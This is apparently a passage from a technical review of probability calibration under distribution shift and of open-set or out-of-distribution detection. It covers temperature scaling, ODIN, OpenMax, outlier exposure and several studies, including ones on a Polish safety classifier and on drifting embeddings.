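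### A Polish safety classifier and drifting embeddings

In *Baszta*, a report from the company Billennium, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) also found that temperature scaling did better than more flexible maps, in this case on a Polish safety classifier. They trained the classifier to detect five kinds of content, such as hate and crime, and tested it on 520 adversarial prompts. Most of the training texts were statements, but most of the test prompts were instructions to a chatbot. The classifier still ranked the prompts well, but it gave harmful ones much lower probabilities, which put many of them below the decision threshold. Fitting a separate temperature for each category corrected this, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression did not.

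This result is weaker evidence for transfer than it sounds. Temperature scaling can't move a single-category probability across 0.5, so the result also depended on new decision thresholds, which Górski and colleagues tuned on part of the same benchmark. The company had also used that benchmark to select its best model. The benchmark is 97% crime-related and contains almost no safe text, and thresholds fitted on it flagged every safe input as crime. Refitting them with a balanced set corrected this but missed more of the adversarial prompts. Temperature scaling improved the Brier score but not ECE.

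Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied a shift caused by updating the language model that supplies a classifier's inputs. Some safety classifiers read embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, and a new version of the model may represent the same text differently. The researchers trained logistic regression on the embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, then simulated an update by perturbing the embeddings of the test comments.

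Accuracy fell to 51.7%, barely better than guessing, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. About 72% of the mistakes were made with confidence above 0.8. The paper gives two figures for the ECE at the strongest perturbation, 22.6% and 26.9%, and either would be severe. Confidence stays high because a random perturbation can change the sign of a logit without reducing its magnitude, which turns a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one.

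Sahoo and colleagues describe the perturbation that causes the collapse as a rotation of about 1°, which is correct if the embedding moves by 0.02 in one fixed direction. But in their random-noise version, each of the embedding's 896 numbers changes by about 0.02, which rotates it by about 30°. They did not test a real model update, so it is unclear how often one would cause such a failure.

### Why the results differ

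These studies cover quite different changes, and few of them come close to strict input shift.

| Study | What changed | Main obstacle for a source-fitted map |
|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | artificial corruption of the inputs | clean data don't cover corrupted data |
| Roschewitz and colleagues | equipment, place, population or style | class proportions also changed in half of the tasks |
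| Liu and colleagues | source and style of the text, share of unsafe content | benchmarks may also define "unsafe" differently |
| Afrin and Shihab | kind of question | little measurable overlap, and different accuracy |
| Górski and colleagues | statements became instructions | almost all target prompts were harmful |
| Sahoo and colleagues | embeddings of the same texts | the same embedding no longer implied the same label |

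Temperature scaling works best when the classifier is overconfident on both the source and the target data. The temperature fitted on the source data then at least moves the target probabilities in the right direction, as it did for the corrupted images and most of the judges. If the source probabilities need little correction, or correction in the other direction, the fitted temperature can make calibration on the target data worse. Averaging over several networks or adding outliers lowers confidence further, which helps as long as the shift makes the task harder.

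Platt scaling and isotonic regression can correct more kinds of error than temperature scaling, but they also learn how common each outcome is at each score in the source data. When that relationship changes, the extra flexibility hurts calibration, which probably explains why both methods did worse than temperature scaling for the judges and the Polish classifier. Platt scaling worked much better with labels from the target task.

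Changing the temperature could not have corrected for the drifting embeddings, because the order of the scores carried almost no information about which comments were toxic. The only justified probability was about 0.5 for every comment. Sahoo and colleagues propose retraining the classifier after every update of the language model.

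## Why scores over known classes do not detect new classes

When new classes may arrive, a developer needs the new-class probability u(x) as well as the probabilities of the known classes. u(x) depends on how common the new classes are and what their members look like, and the source data contain neither. Many detectors use the classifier's confidence as a substitute, and with a good classifier this detects a fair share of new-class inputs. But calibrating the confidence doesn't make it an estimate of u(x).

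### What the new-class probability depends on

For an input x, let r be how much likelier the input is under the new classes than under the known ones:

r = q(x | new) / q(x | known)

Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier formula, u(x) = ε · q(x | new) / q(x), by q(x | known) gives

u(x) = εr / (εr + 1 − ε)

Suppose 10% of a shelter's animals are rabbits. If photographs like x are ten times as common among the cats and dogs as among the rabbits, r is 0.1 and u(x) is about 0.011. If they are equally common in both groups, r is 1 and u(x) is 0.10, the same as ε. If they are nine times as common among the rabbits, r is 9 and u(x) is 0.50. A perfect cat-or-dog classifier could output 0.881 for cat in all three cases.

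No map fitted only on source data, however flexible, can supply u(x). Two shelters could have cats and dogs that match the source data exactly, while the first takes in no other animals and 10% of the animals at the second are foxes. Among the first shelter's photographs that the map gives some new-class probability v, none shows a new class, so v must be 0 to be calibrated. If a fox photograph at the second shelter is nine times as likely as a cat or dog photograph to get v, half the photographs there with that value show foxes, so v must be 0.5. Both shelters share the same source data and therefore the same map, so v is wrong by at least 0.25 at one of them.

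Afrin and Shihab's proof about shifts in known labels uses the same kind of argument. Unlabelled photographs from the two shelters might look different, but determining ε from them requires further assumptions.

### Detection scores based on confidence

The usual heuristic is that if a classifier can't decide which known class is right, perhaps none of them is. Researchers use it both in open-set recognition, which means classifying known inputs and flagging new classes, and in out-of-distribution detection, a broader term that can also cover known classes with an unfamiliar appearance. Four common scores need only the logits:

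- The maximum softmax probability is the confidence itself. A low value suggests a new class.
- The maximum logit is the largest zₖ, before the softmax. A low value suggests a new class.
- Entropy, −Σₖ sₖ log sₖ, measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability. A high value suggests a new class.
- Energy is −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), as in energy-based calibration. A high value suggests a new class.

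These scores can disagree, even with only two classes:

| Logits for cat and dog | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.881 | 2 | 0.365 | −2.13 |
| (12, 10) | 0.881 | 12 | 0.365 | −12.13 |
| (7, 7) | 0.500 | 7 | 0.693 | −7.69 |

Confidence and entropy rank the third photograph as the most suspicious, while maximum logit and energy rank the first as the most suspicious. Maximum logit and energy also depend on the overall level of the logits. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) reports that the energy score was meant to be a better guide to whether an input comes from the training distribution. However, adding a constant to every logit leaves the log loss unchanged, so the loss itself does not train a network to make this level reflect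 how familiar an input is.

### What changing the temperature can do

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, divided by the temperature T. A photograph with a larger gap has higher confidence at every temperature, so temperature scaling can't change how photographs rank by confidence and therefore can't change AUROC. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested a ResNet and a transformer on two medical datasets with two classes each, and AUROC was the same to every reported digit with and without temperature scaling.

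With three classes the order can change. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and two photographs have logits (8, 6, 0) and (3, 0, 0). Their confidences at different temperatures are:

| Logits | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6, 0) | 0.881 | 0.721 | 0.3344 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.909 | 0.691 | 0.3340 |

At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits, cat and dog, which is 2 for the first photograph and 3 for the second. At high temperatures, it depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 5 for the first photograph and 3 for the second.

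ODIN, a detection method from Liang, Li and Srikant's *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), uses this. They noticed that a known image often has a second logit close to its highest, but a wide spread among the others. A dog's logits might be high for dog, nearly as high for cat, and very low for car and truck. In an unfamiliar image, one logit might stand out while the rest are close together. A high temperature then ranks the known image above the unfamiliar one. ODIN also changes each image very slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, which tends to rise more for known images.

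Liang and colleagues typically used a temperature of 1,000 and found little further benefit above about 100. They chose the temperature based on how well it separated known images from 1,000 held-out outlier images. One of their networks correctly classified about 95% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, but dividing logits of ordinary size by 1,000 would leave its confidence near 10% on every photograph. The resulting scores can be useful for ranking but not as probabilities.

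For that network, ODIN cut the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3% when the outliers were crops from TinyImageNet, a different image collection. The gain was much smaller in a test closer to the arrival of a new class, in which Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and used the other 20 as new ones. In that test, the false positive rate fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. ODIN probably helped more in the first test because the outliers also differed from the training photographs in how the images had been prepared.

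Ordinary calibration temperatures have even less effect on detection. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured ECE and AUROC for a small ResNet before and after temperature scaling, using other image datasets as the outliers:

| Training data | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.38% | 0.31% | 0.983 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.47% | 1.28% | 0.884 | 0.883 |
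| CIFAR-100 | 13.33% | 4.39% | 0.750 | 0.755 |

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling removed two thirds of the calibration error and hardly affected detection. On MNIST, where there was almost no calibration error to correct, detection got worse. For synthetic outliers made by multiplying an input value by ten, AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.880 to 0.931, which is more than the 1% that Azizmalayeri and colleagues give as the largest gain across all their experiments.

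### Ambiguous known images and confident mistakes

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough criticism of the heuristic in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, while detection requires the probability that the input comes from outside the known classes. If so, the scores should reject ambiguous inputs from known classes and accept new inputs that resemble a single known class.

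Both failures occur. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one class, so a good classifier should divide its probability among those classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside the usual 1,000. The AUROC for separating the two sets was only about 0.6, so the scores did not reliably distinguish ambiguous photographs from images of new classes.

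In one experiment, a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks classified many pictures of dogs as trucks, with confidences that completely overlapped those of real trucks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet made the same kind of mistake, so the small network and the odd choice of classes alone don't explain it. On pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, all the logit-based scores did about as well as chance at detecting that they were new.

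Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on familiar text was 96.3%. When they set each threshold to accept 95% of that text, the logit-based scores also accepted 95% to 96% of SNLI examples and 83% to 88% of QNLI examples. The SNLI result is weak evidence about new classes because SNLI has the same three labels and differs mainly in that its text comes from image captions, so accepting its examples may well be correct. QNLI is a better test because its examples come from a different task, built on questions and answers.

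### Distances and densities

The logits summarize the network's features, the numbers in its last hidden layer, so a detector might do better by using the features directly. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class average. This distance gives less weight to directions in which the known inputs vary a lot.

However, training a classifier does little to encourage features that don't help separate its known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as the new class. Separating cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' features fell almost entirely among the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Density-aware calibration, which raises the temperature with distance from the training data, would have the same difficulty.

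To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on features from images of both known and new classes. A real detector can't be trained this way because it has no examples of the new classes. The oracle still made mistakes on held-out images from the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That slightly overstates the result, because the oracle was a linear classifier and a nonlinear one might have found differences that it missed.

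Their second test, which doesn't depend on this point, reduced the features to the directions most useful for detecting a particular outlier dataset. This raised AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals from another collection. A developer who doesn't know what the new class will be can't know which directions to keep. Methods that combine features with logits improved detection of textures but brought no consistent gain elsewhere.

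Another approach is to train a generative model to estimate the density of known inputs, q(x | known), and flag inputs with low density. This supplies the denominator of r but not the numerator. In an example from Li and colleagues, each input is a single number. Known inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0, new ones follow a bell curve centred at 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The ratio r is 7.39 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2, so with ε = 0.1, u(x) is 0.45 at 2 and 0.0003 at −2. Yet even a perfect model of the known inputs would give both values the same density.

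Density also depends on distinctions that may be irrelevant. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is will typically make a dog look 100 times as unusual as a cat, although both are known animals. In practice, better generative models were not reliably better detectors. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on plants and animals but failed badly on textures, many of which it could reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

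### Uncertainty about the model

Some methods try to measure how much a prediction depends on having seen limited data. This is epistemic uncertainty, and one can estimate it by comparing several models that all fit the data. Total entropy then splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + epistemic uncertainty

If two networks both give a photograph 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, the total uncertainty is 0.693, all of it attributed to ambiguity in the photograph. The epistemic part is zero because the two predictions are the same. If one network gives 0.95 for cat and the other 0.95 for dog, the total is still 0.693, but 0.495 of it is epistemic. This is an improvement on confidence, because the averaged prediction has a confidence of 0.5 in both cases.

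Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as source data accumulate, while new classes don't become less likely. With unlimited source data, all plausible models would make the same predictions for every input, including photographs of a new class such as rabbits. The researchers tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that modeled uncertainty only in its last layer. As the training set grew, detection of new classes got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network.

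The argument assumes that more data from the known classes will determine what the model predicts everywhere. This is true of a model with a fixed set of parameters that the data can identify, but more flexible models may remain uncertain where they have no data. That uncertainty could be a better warning sign, but it is still about whether an input is a cat or a dog, which is not the same as u(x).

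### Calibrated models outside their training range

High confidence far from the training data follows mathematically from the structure of a ReLU network, not from a flaw in training. The network's hidden units replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. This makes the network piecewise linear, and far enough out in any direction only one linear piece remains. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that confidence can then approach 1. If the gap between the cat and dog logits is 2 at some distance from the data and grows in proportion to that distance, confidence is 0.881 there and 0.99995 five times as far out. A temperature of 2 only delays this, so that confidence reaches 0.99995 at ten times the distance instead of five.

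Azizmalayeri and colleagues produced this effect with records from intensive-care patients. They trained a ResNet to predict which patients would die, then multiplied one measurement at a time by 10, 100 or 1,000. AUROC for confidence was 0.479, 0.306 and 0.132, so the network became more confident as the values became more extreme. A transformer, to which the proof doesn't apply, reached 0.517, 0.561 and 0.717. Adding a penalty for unusually large values in the last hidden layer raised the ResNet's AUROC at the largest multiple to 0.936. But new classes don't have to produce extreme values. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the same penalty raised AUROC on real images from other datasets only from 0.750 to 0.751.

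In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) directly tested calibrated models outside their training range. They generated two classes of points in a plane from known formulas so that they could compare each model's output with the true probability. They tested four kinds of neural network, including an ensemble and one with dropout, and two Bayesian methods that don't assume a fixed number of parameters. All six were reasonably well calibrated where training points were plentiful, within a distance of about 20 or 30 from the centre.

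Grefsrud and colleagues then tested points at distances of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000. Most of the neural networks gave a probability near 1 with almost no uncertainty. A Gaussian process, one of the Bayesian methods, gave about 0.5 with high uncertainty. In a wider search of settings, most of the networks that avoided extreme probabilities had learned the original task badly.

A probability near 1 could be correct here, because under the formulas that generated the data, one class is almost certain at such distances. For one of the two datasets, the networks matched the true probabilities well into the tail. The problem is that they had no evidence for this near-certainty. In a further dataset the two classes were identical, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, three of the four kinds of network gave probabilities that varied widely with their settings and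 with direction. The fourth could give 0.5, but with almost no uncertainty about that value. The Gaussian process also approached 0.5 everywhere as training data accumulated, and its uncertainty about that value almost disappeared, as Li and colleagues predict.

There is also a theoretical reason why good calibration doesn't make a model cautious where data are missing. If the only example seen so far is a cat, an unbiased estimate of the share of cats is 100%, while a cautious estimate that starts from a uniform prior is 2/3. The two estimates agree where data are plentiful, so checking calibration there can't show which one a model resembles elsewhere. Grefsrud and colleagues used only three simple datasets and warn against generalising from them. They also tested distant points rather than new classes, and even the Gaussian process divided all its probability between the two known labels.

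### Why the heuristic often works

Despite these failures, confidence is a useful detector in many experiments, and better classifiers tend to make better detectors. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained networks on some of the classes in standard image datasets and treated the rest as new. Across methods and datasets, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the new ones. Across various networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the new classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. Among ResNets, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

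Vaze and colleagues therefore tried to improve detection by training an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied versions of its training images and other standard improvements, and using its maximum logit as the score. This method beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks, including those of methods designed to detect new classes.

A plausible explanation for the correlation is that more accurate classifiers have learned more features. If a network recognises cats by their ears, eyes, fur and posture, a rabbit will match only some of these and get a lower cat logit than a real cat. Vaze and colleagues instead argue that more accurate models should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a better sign of a new class. This is less plausible. The link between accuracy and calibration is doubtful, since Guo and colleagues saw accuracy improve while probabilities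 got worse, and Hekler and colleagues found a more accurate network with a higher ECE. Even if the link held, calibration on cats and dogs doesn't constrain the confidence given to rabbits.

Pretraining on broad data can teach a classifier even more features. The table gives the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate for some of the 14 ImageNet classifiers that Li and colleagues tested, with confidence as the score.

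| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 55.1% |
| ViT-L/14, pretrained with CLIP | 68.6% | 54.3% |
| ViT-G/14, pretrained with DINOv2 | 56.2% | 48.0% |

The largest network did much better than the smallest but still accepted more than half of the images in ImageNet-OOD. Using the maximum logit instead of confidence lowered this share to 44.8%. Over all 14 networks and three outlier datasets, the share accepted using confidence averaged 66.5%. Even for the largest network, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and no practical method came close to the oracle.

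Some of the gains from pretraining arise because the network has already seen the supposedly new classes. Among 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose steadily with accuracy up to about 75% and varied more after that, depending on the pretraining data. It jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the images in ImageNet-OOD come. Vaze and colleagues found that a vision transformer did better than its accuracy would predict because it had learned the "new" classes in pretraining, before they were removed from its list of labels. A developer can benefit from this in practice, but it is weak evidence that a network will detect classes that are absent from the pretraining data too.

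Vaze and colleagues show that the ranking of inputs by confidence improves as classifiers improve. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, who show that the ranking remains poor for some new classes and that one cannot tell which ones from the source data. In the formula, the heuristic works when r is high among low-confidence inputs, which is often true but depends on the new class. Outlier data or an extra output for new classes can help, though Li and colleagues found that the extra output worked only for new classes similar to the outliers.

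A good ranking does not determine u(x). With the threshold used in the table, the largest network rejects 5% of known images and 43.8% of ImageNet-OOD images, so r for the rejected group is 8.76. If 10% of the target data belong to new classes of this kind, 49% of the rejected images are new, compared with 8% if only 1% of the data do. If the network can't distinguish the new class from known images, as with the striped textures, r is about 1 and a rejected image is no more likely to be new than any other.

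## Adding an unknown output to the classifier

An ordinary softmax over the K known classes has no output for the new-class probability u(x), so an obvious remedy is to add an unknown output. Because the source data contain no new classes to learn this output from, every method needs a stand-in for them, which may be distance from the known classes, artificial examples, or real images and texts from other datasets. The unknown output equals u(x) only if the stand-in matches the new classes that actually arrive.

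### OpenMax

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult (2015) introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, adds an unknown output to a trained network without retraining it. The preparation uses only the training data:

1. For each known class, average the logit vectors of the training examples that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure the distance from each of these examples to its class average.
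3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances in each class. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.

The network then handles each later input as follows:

1. Take the α classes with the largest logits (ten, in the experiments). For each one, use the fitted curve to compute F, which is near 0 if the input is close to the class average and near 1 if it is farther away than almost any correctly classified example.
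2. Multiply the logit of the class ranked i-th by the weight 1 − F · (α − i) / α.
3. Add up the amounts removed from the logits, and make the total the logit of the unknown output.
4. Apply the softmax to all K + 1 logits.

The paper's printed pseudocode has the weight rising with distance, but the method can reject distant inputs only if the weight falls.

Suppose a photograph has logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. An ordinary softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. With α = 2, the weight for cat is 1 − F/2 and the weight for dog is always 1. If the photograph is very far from the cat average, F is about 1, so the weight for cat is about 0.5. The cat logit then falls to about 2, the dog logit stays at 1, and the unknown output gets the 2 removed from cat. The resulting probabilities are about 0.42 for cat, 0.16 for dog and 0.42 for unknown.

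OpenMax rejects an input if the unknown output is the largest or if the largest probability is below a threshold. Bendale and Boult tested it on 80,000 images: 50,000 from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 15,000 from 360 other classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which researchers generated to get high confidence while looking like nothing recognisable. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a threshold on confidence did, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It did less well on new classes that closely resembled known ones, such as a different kind of shark, because their logits may be close to the known class's average.

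Researchers still use the method. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues, 2025) compares it with other methods on images from automatic cameras, which also photograph non-plankton particles and species missing from the training data.

### Why 0.42 is not a frequency

OpenMax's unknown output of 0.42 doesn't depend on how often such photographs show a new class. The Weibull curves describe how far correctly classified cats and dogs lie from their class averages. They are fitted only on source data, and no map fitted that way can give u(x).

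Moving the removed amount to the unknown output is also a convention, and its effect depends on the overall level of the logits. A second network whose logits are all 10 higher gives the photograph logits of (14, 11) and the same softmax probabilities as before. The class averages also move by 10, so ordinary distances don't change and the weight for cat is still 0.5. But the adjusted logits are 7 for cat, 11 for dog and 7 for unknown, which gives dog a probability of 0.96 and the unknown output only 0.02.

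OpenMax assigns some unknown probability even to a perfectly typical input. If F is 0 for every class, OpenMax removes nothing from the logits and the unknown logit is 0, which still adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator. For the logits (2, 0), the unknown output is then 0.107, the same as the output for dog.

Bendale and Boult use some outside images to choose the number of distances, the number of classes to adjust and the rejection threshold that give the best F-measure. F-measure depends on whether the system accepts and rejects the right images, not on whether 42% of the images with an unknown output of 0.42 are new. They call the unknown logit a "pseudo-activation", and *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) calls the result a "pseudo-probability". The method gives no reason to expect the outputs to match the frequencies in a particular dataset, although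 they might, and a developer could check by measuring their ECE.

### An energy-based unknown output

Instead of adjusting a finished network, developers can train one with K + 1 logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Open-World Uncertainty Modeling for Confidence Calibration*, do this without any outlier data. Write hₖ for the probability of known class k, h_y for that of the true class, and h_u for the unknown output. They minimise

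average over source examples of −log h_y + λ · (average over stand-ins of −log h_u)

The stand-ins are artificial feature vectors, which the training procedure generates by repeatedly making small, partly random changes to a vector, guided by the network's current unknown output. ("Energy" here means log h_u, not the energy score computed from ordinary logits.) Training on the source examples lowers the unknown output where training data are plentiful, and training on the stand-ins raises it elsewhere. A λ of 0.1 gave the best calibration.

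Wang and colleagues argue that, after training, the known outputs add up to a constant multiple of the density of the training data:

1 − h_u(x) = c · p(x)

The proof assumes that stand-ins are most common where the unknown output is high, but the sampling rule moves towards features where that output is low. With this rule, the two parts of the loss balance at a total that still rises with p(x) but isn't proportional to it.

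Even with an exact proportion, h_u would not equal u(x), because the density of the known inputs does not measure how common an input is among the new classes. If the known inputs are distributed as in training, the two can agree only if new classes fill exactly the gaps that the known ones leave. Otherwise, unusual members of known classes get too much unknown probability. Suppose photographs of ordinary cats have an unknown output of 0.05, and photographs of hairless cats are a tenth as dense in the training data. The known outputs for a hairless cat add up to 0.095, so its unknown output is 0.905, even at a shelter that takes in only cats and dogs.

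The published calibration results are impressive, but they don't show how well the unknown output works. On CIFAR-100, where every test photograph belonged to a known class, ECE was 19.1% for an ordinary network, 2.5% after temperature scaling and 1.08% with the new method. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed CIFAR-100 photographs with pictures of house numbers and kept only predictions with confidence above 0.75. The share of these predictions that were correct rose from 26.9% to 32.7%, so about two thirds were still wrong.

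### Placeholders and artificial examples

Zhou, Ye and Zhan, in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, start with a trained classifier, add an unknown output and then fine-tune the network. For each known example, the loss is in effect

−log h_y − β · log[h_u / (1 − h_y)]

The second term leaves out the true class and rewards the network for giving most of the remaining probability to unknown. Suppose a cat photograph gets 0.90 for cat, 0.02 for dog and 0.08 for unknown. The logarithm in the second term contributes 0.22, compared with 1.61 if the values for dog and unknown were swapped. The network therefore learns to rank unknown second for inputs from known classes. For an input from a new class, no known class is correct, so unknown is meant to come first.

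The method also makes artificial examples by mixing the features of two training examples from different classes in a middle layer of the network. The loss on each mixture is −γ · log h_u, so the network learns to label a mixture of cat and dog features as unknown. Making these examples is quick and needs no outside data. But a real photograph of a cat and a dog together, or a blurred one that could show either, may have similar features. The unknown output may then rise because of uncertainty about which known class is right, which also makes low confidence an unreliable sign of a new class.

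After training, Zhou and colleagues add a constant to the unknown logit so that the classifier accepts 95% of known validation examples as known. The classifier therefore rejects about 5% of known inputs, whether new classes are rare or common. A classifier that chose the most likely label using calibrated probabilities would reject fewer known inputs as new classes became rarer, and none if there were no new classes.

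Artificial examples can also come from a generative network, but they don't always help. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) compared generated and real images as outliers on which a classifier is trained to have low confidence. With a threshold that caught 95% of new inputs, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier wrongly flagged 32.3% of photographs from known classes. Training on generated outliers raised this to 37.3%, and further training on real ones lowered it to 11.8%.

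### Training on outlier data

There are two common ways to label real outliers. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, keeps the K known outputs and trains the classifier to divide its probability evenly among them for every outlier:

average over source examples of −log s_y + λ · (average over outliers of −(1/K) Σₖ log sₖ)

This loss has the same form as the one for fitting a calibration map with outliers, but here training changes the whole network. The extra-class method of *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) instead treats the outliers as one more class and trains with ordinary log loss, which is −log h_y for a source example and −log h_u for an outlier.

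The outputs that minimise these losses show what each method can express. Let o(x) be the distribution of the outliers and π the share of the total training weight that they carry. With λ = 0.5, the value Hendrycks and colleagues used for images, π is one third. Define

v(x) = π · o(x) / [π · o(x) + (1 − π) · p(x)]

This is the probability that a training input x is an outlier. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, the ideal outputs are

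- with uniform labels, sₖ(x) = (1 − v(x)) · p(k | x) + v(x) / K
- with an extra class, hₖ(x) = (1 − v(x)) · p(k | x) and h_u(x) = v(x)

Uniform labels mix the two kinds of uncertainty. If a photograph has v = 0.3 and a true cat probability of 0.881 given that the animal is known, the ideal output for cat is 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.15 = 0.767. A photograph that certainly shows a known animal, with a cat probability of 0.767, gets the same output. Adding the extra class distinguishes the two photographs, because the first gets 0.617 for cat, 0.083 for dog and 0.3 for unknown, while the second gets 0.767, 0.233 and 0.

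Outlier exposure often works well for detecting outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on outliers from different datasets than the training outliers. At thresholds that caught 95% of the test outliers, it reduced the share of known images wrongly flagged as outliers from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10, from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.3% to 14.0% on Tiny ImageNet. Training with ordinary photographs as outliers also made a classifier of house numbers better at detecting emojis.

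The two papers disagree about which kind of label is better. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject class were less competitive as detectors, while *An Effective Baseline* reports that an extra class often beats more complicated methods. Both comparisons measure how well the methods separate known from new inputs. For estimating u(x), the extra class has the advantage that one of the classifier's outputs can at least represent u(x) directly.

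### When the outliers differ from the new classes

Li and colleagues tested the extra-class method with a deliberately narrow set of outliers. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, and then showed it the other classes of CIFAR-100. It detected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but couldn't reliably detect hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The formula for v(x) explains this, because v(x) is low for hamsters if they look more like the known classes than like the outliers, even in a perfectly trained network.

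Two outlier classes are an extreme case, and more variety helps. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from CIFAR-100, detection improved considerably between 10 and 30 outlier classes but hardly at all beyond 30. More images of the same kind helped little, and using training images with added noise as outliers didn't teach the network to detect other outliers. Li and colleagues accept that an "anything else" class can work if its examples are representative of what will arrive, but they consider this unrealistic in settings like autonomous driving, where each unexpected input is different.

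Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at its original task. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most of the new-class datasets, though not handwritten digits. However, it was less accurate on ordinary test photographs, and its accuracy on known classes with an unfamiliar appearance was more than 10% lower. This is probably because a cat photographed at night, for example, may look more like the outliers than like the cats in the training data, and the network was trained to give uncertain predictions on outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that the effect on accuracy was negligible, but checking accuracy on familiar images can't rule out a loss on unfamiliar ones. Fitting only a temperature with outliers avoids this problem because it never changes the predicted class.

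Putting all new classes into one output may also reduce accuracy on the known classes, even when the outliers used in training come from the new classes themselves. In *Revisiting Unknowns*, Zong, Chi and colleagues (2026) study a setting in which people label successive batches of target images and mark those from new classes as "unknown". In a trial with 40 known and 60 new classes from CIFAR-100, training on the new-class images with their true labels improved accuracy on the known classes. Merging those images into a single class could make accuracy worse than leaving them out. Since the true labels are usually unavailable, the researchers sort the unknown images into clusters and treat each cluster as a class in a second set of outputs.

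Zong and colleagues also change the softmax in these outputs by adding a positive constant γ to every exponential before dividing. An ordinary softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.881 for both the logits (2, 0) and (−3, −5). With γ = 1, the probabilities are 0.807 and 0.510, so weak evidence for every class no longer produces high confidence. How much the confidence should be lowered still depends on the data.

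### Recalibrating outlier labels and detectors

In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that uniform labels discard useful information. A school bus is a new class for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it resembles a truck more than a cat. Their method therefore labels each outlier with the network's own prediction, softened by a temperature learned during training. Suppose the network gives a school bus logits of 4 for truck, 2 for dog and 0 for cat, which give ordinary probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At a temperature of 4, the label becomes 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of one third for each class.

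The table shows how much this lowered the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate compared with ordinary outlier exposure. "Near" outliers resemble the known classes more than "far" ones do.

| Known classes | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.40% | 2.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.64% | 9.11% |
| ImageNet-200 | 2.02% | 2.10% |

Most of the gains are modest, and the smallest is for near outliers on CIFAR-100. Although Wan and colleagues discuss recalibration, they use the temperature only to make training labels and don't apply it to the network's outputs after training. The method has no unknown output, and its labels come from the network's predictions rather than from observed frequencies.

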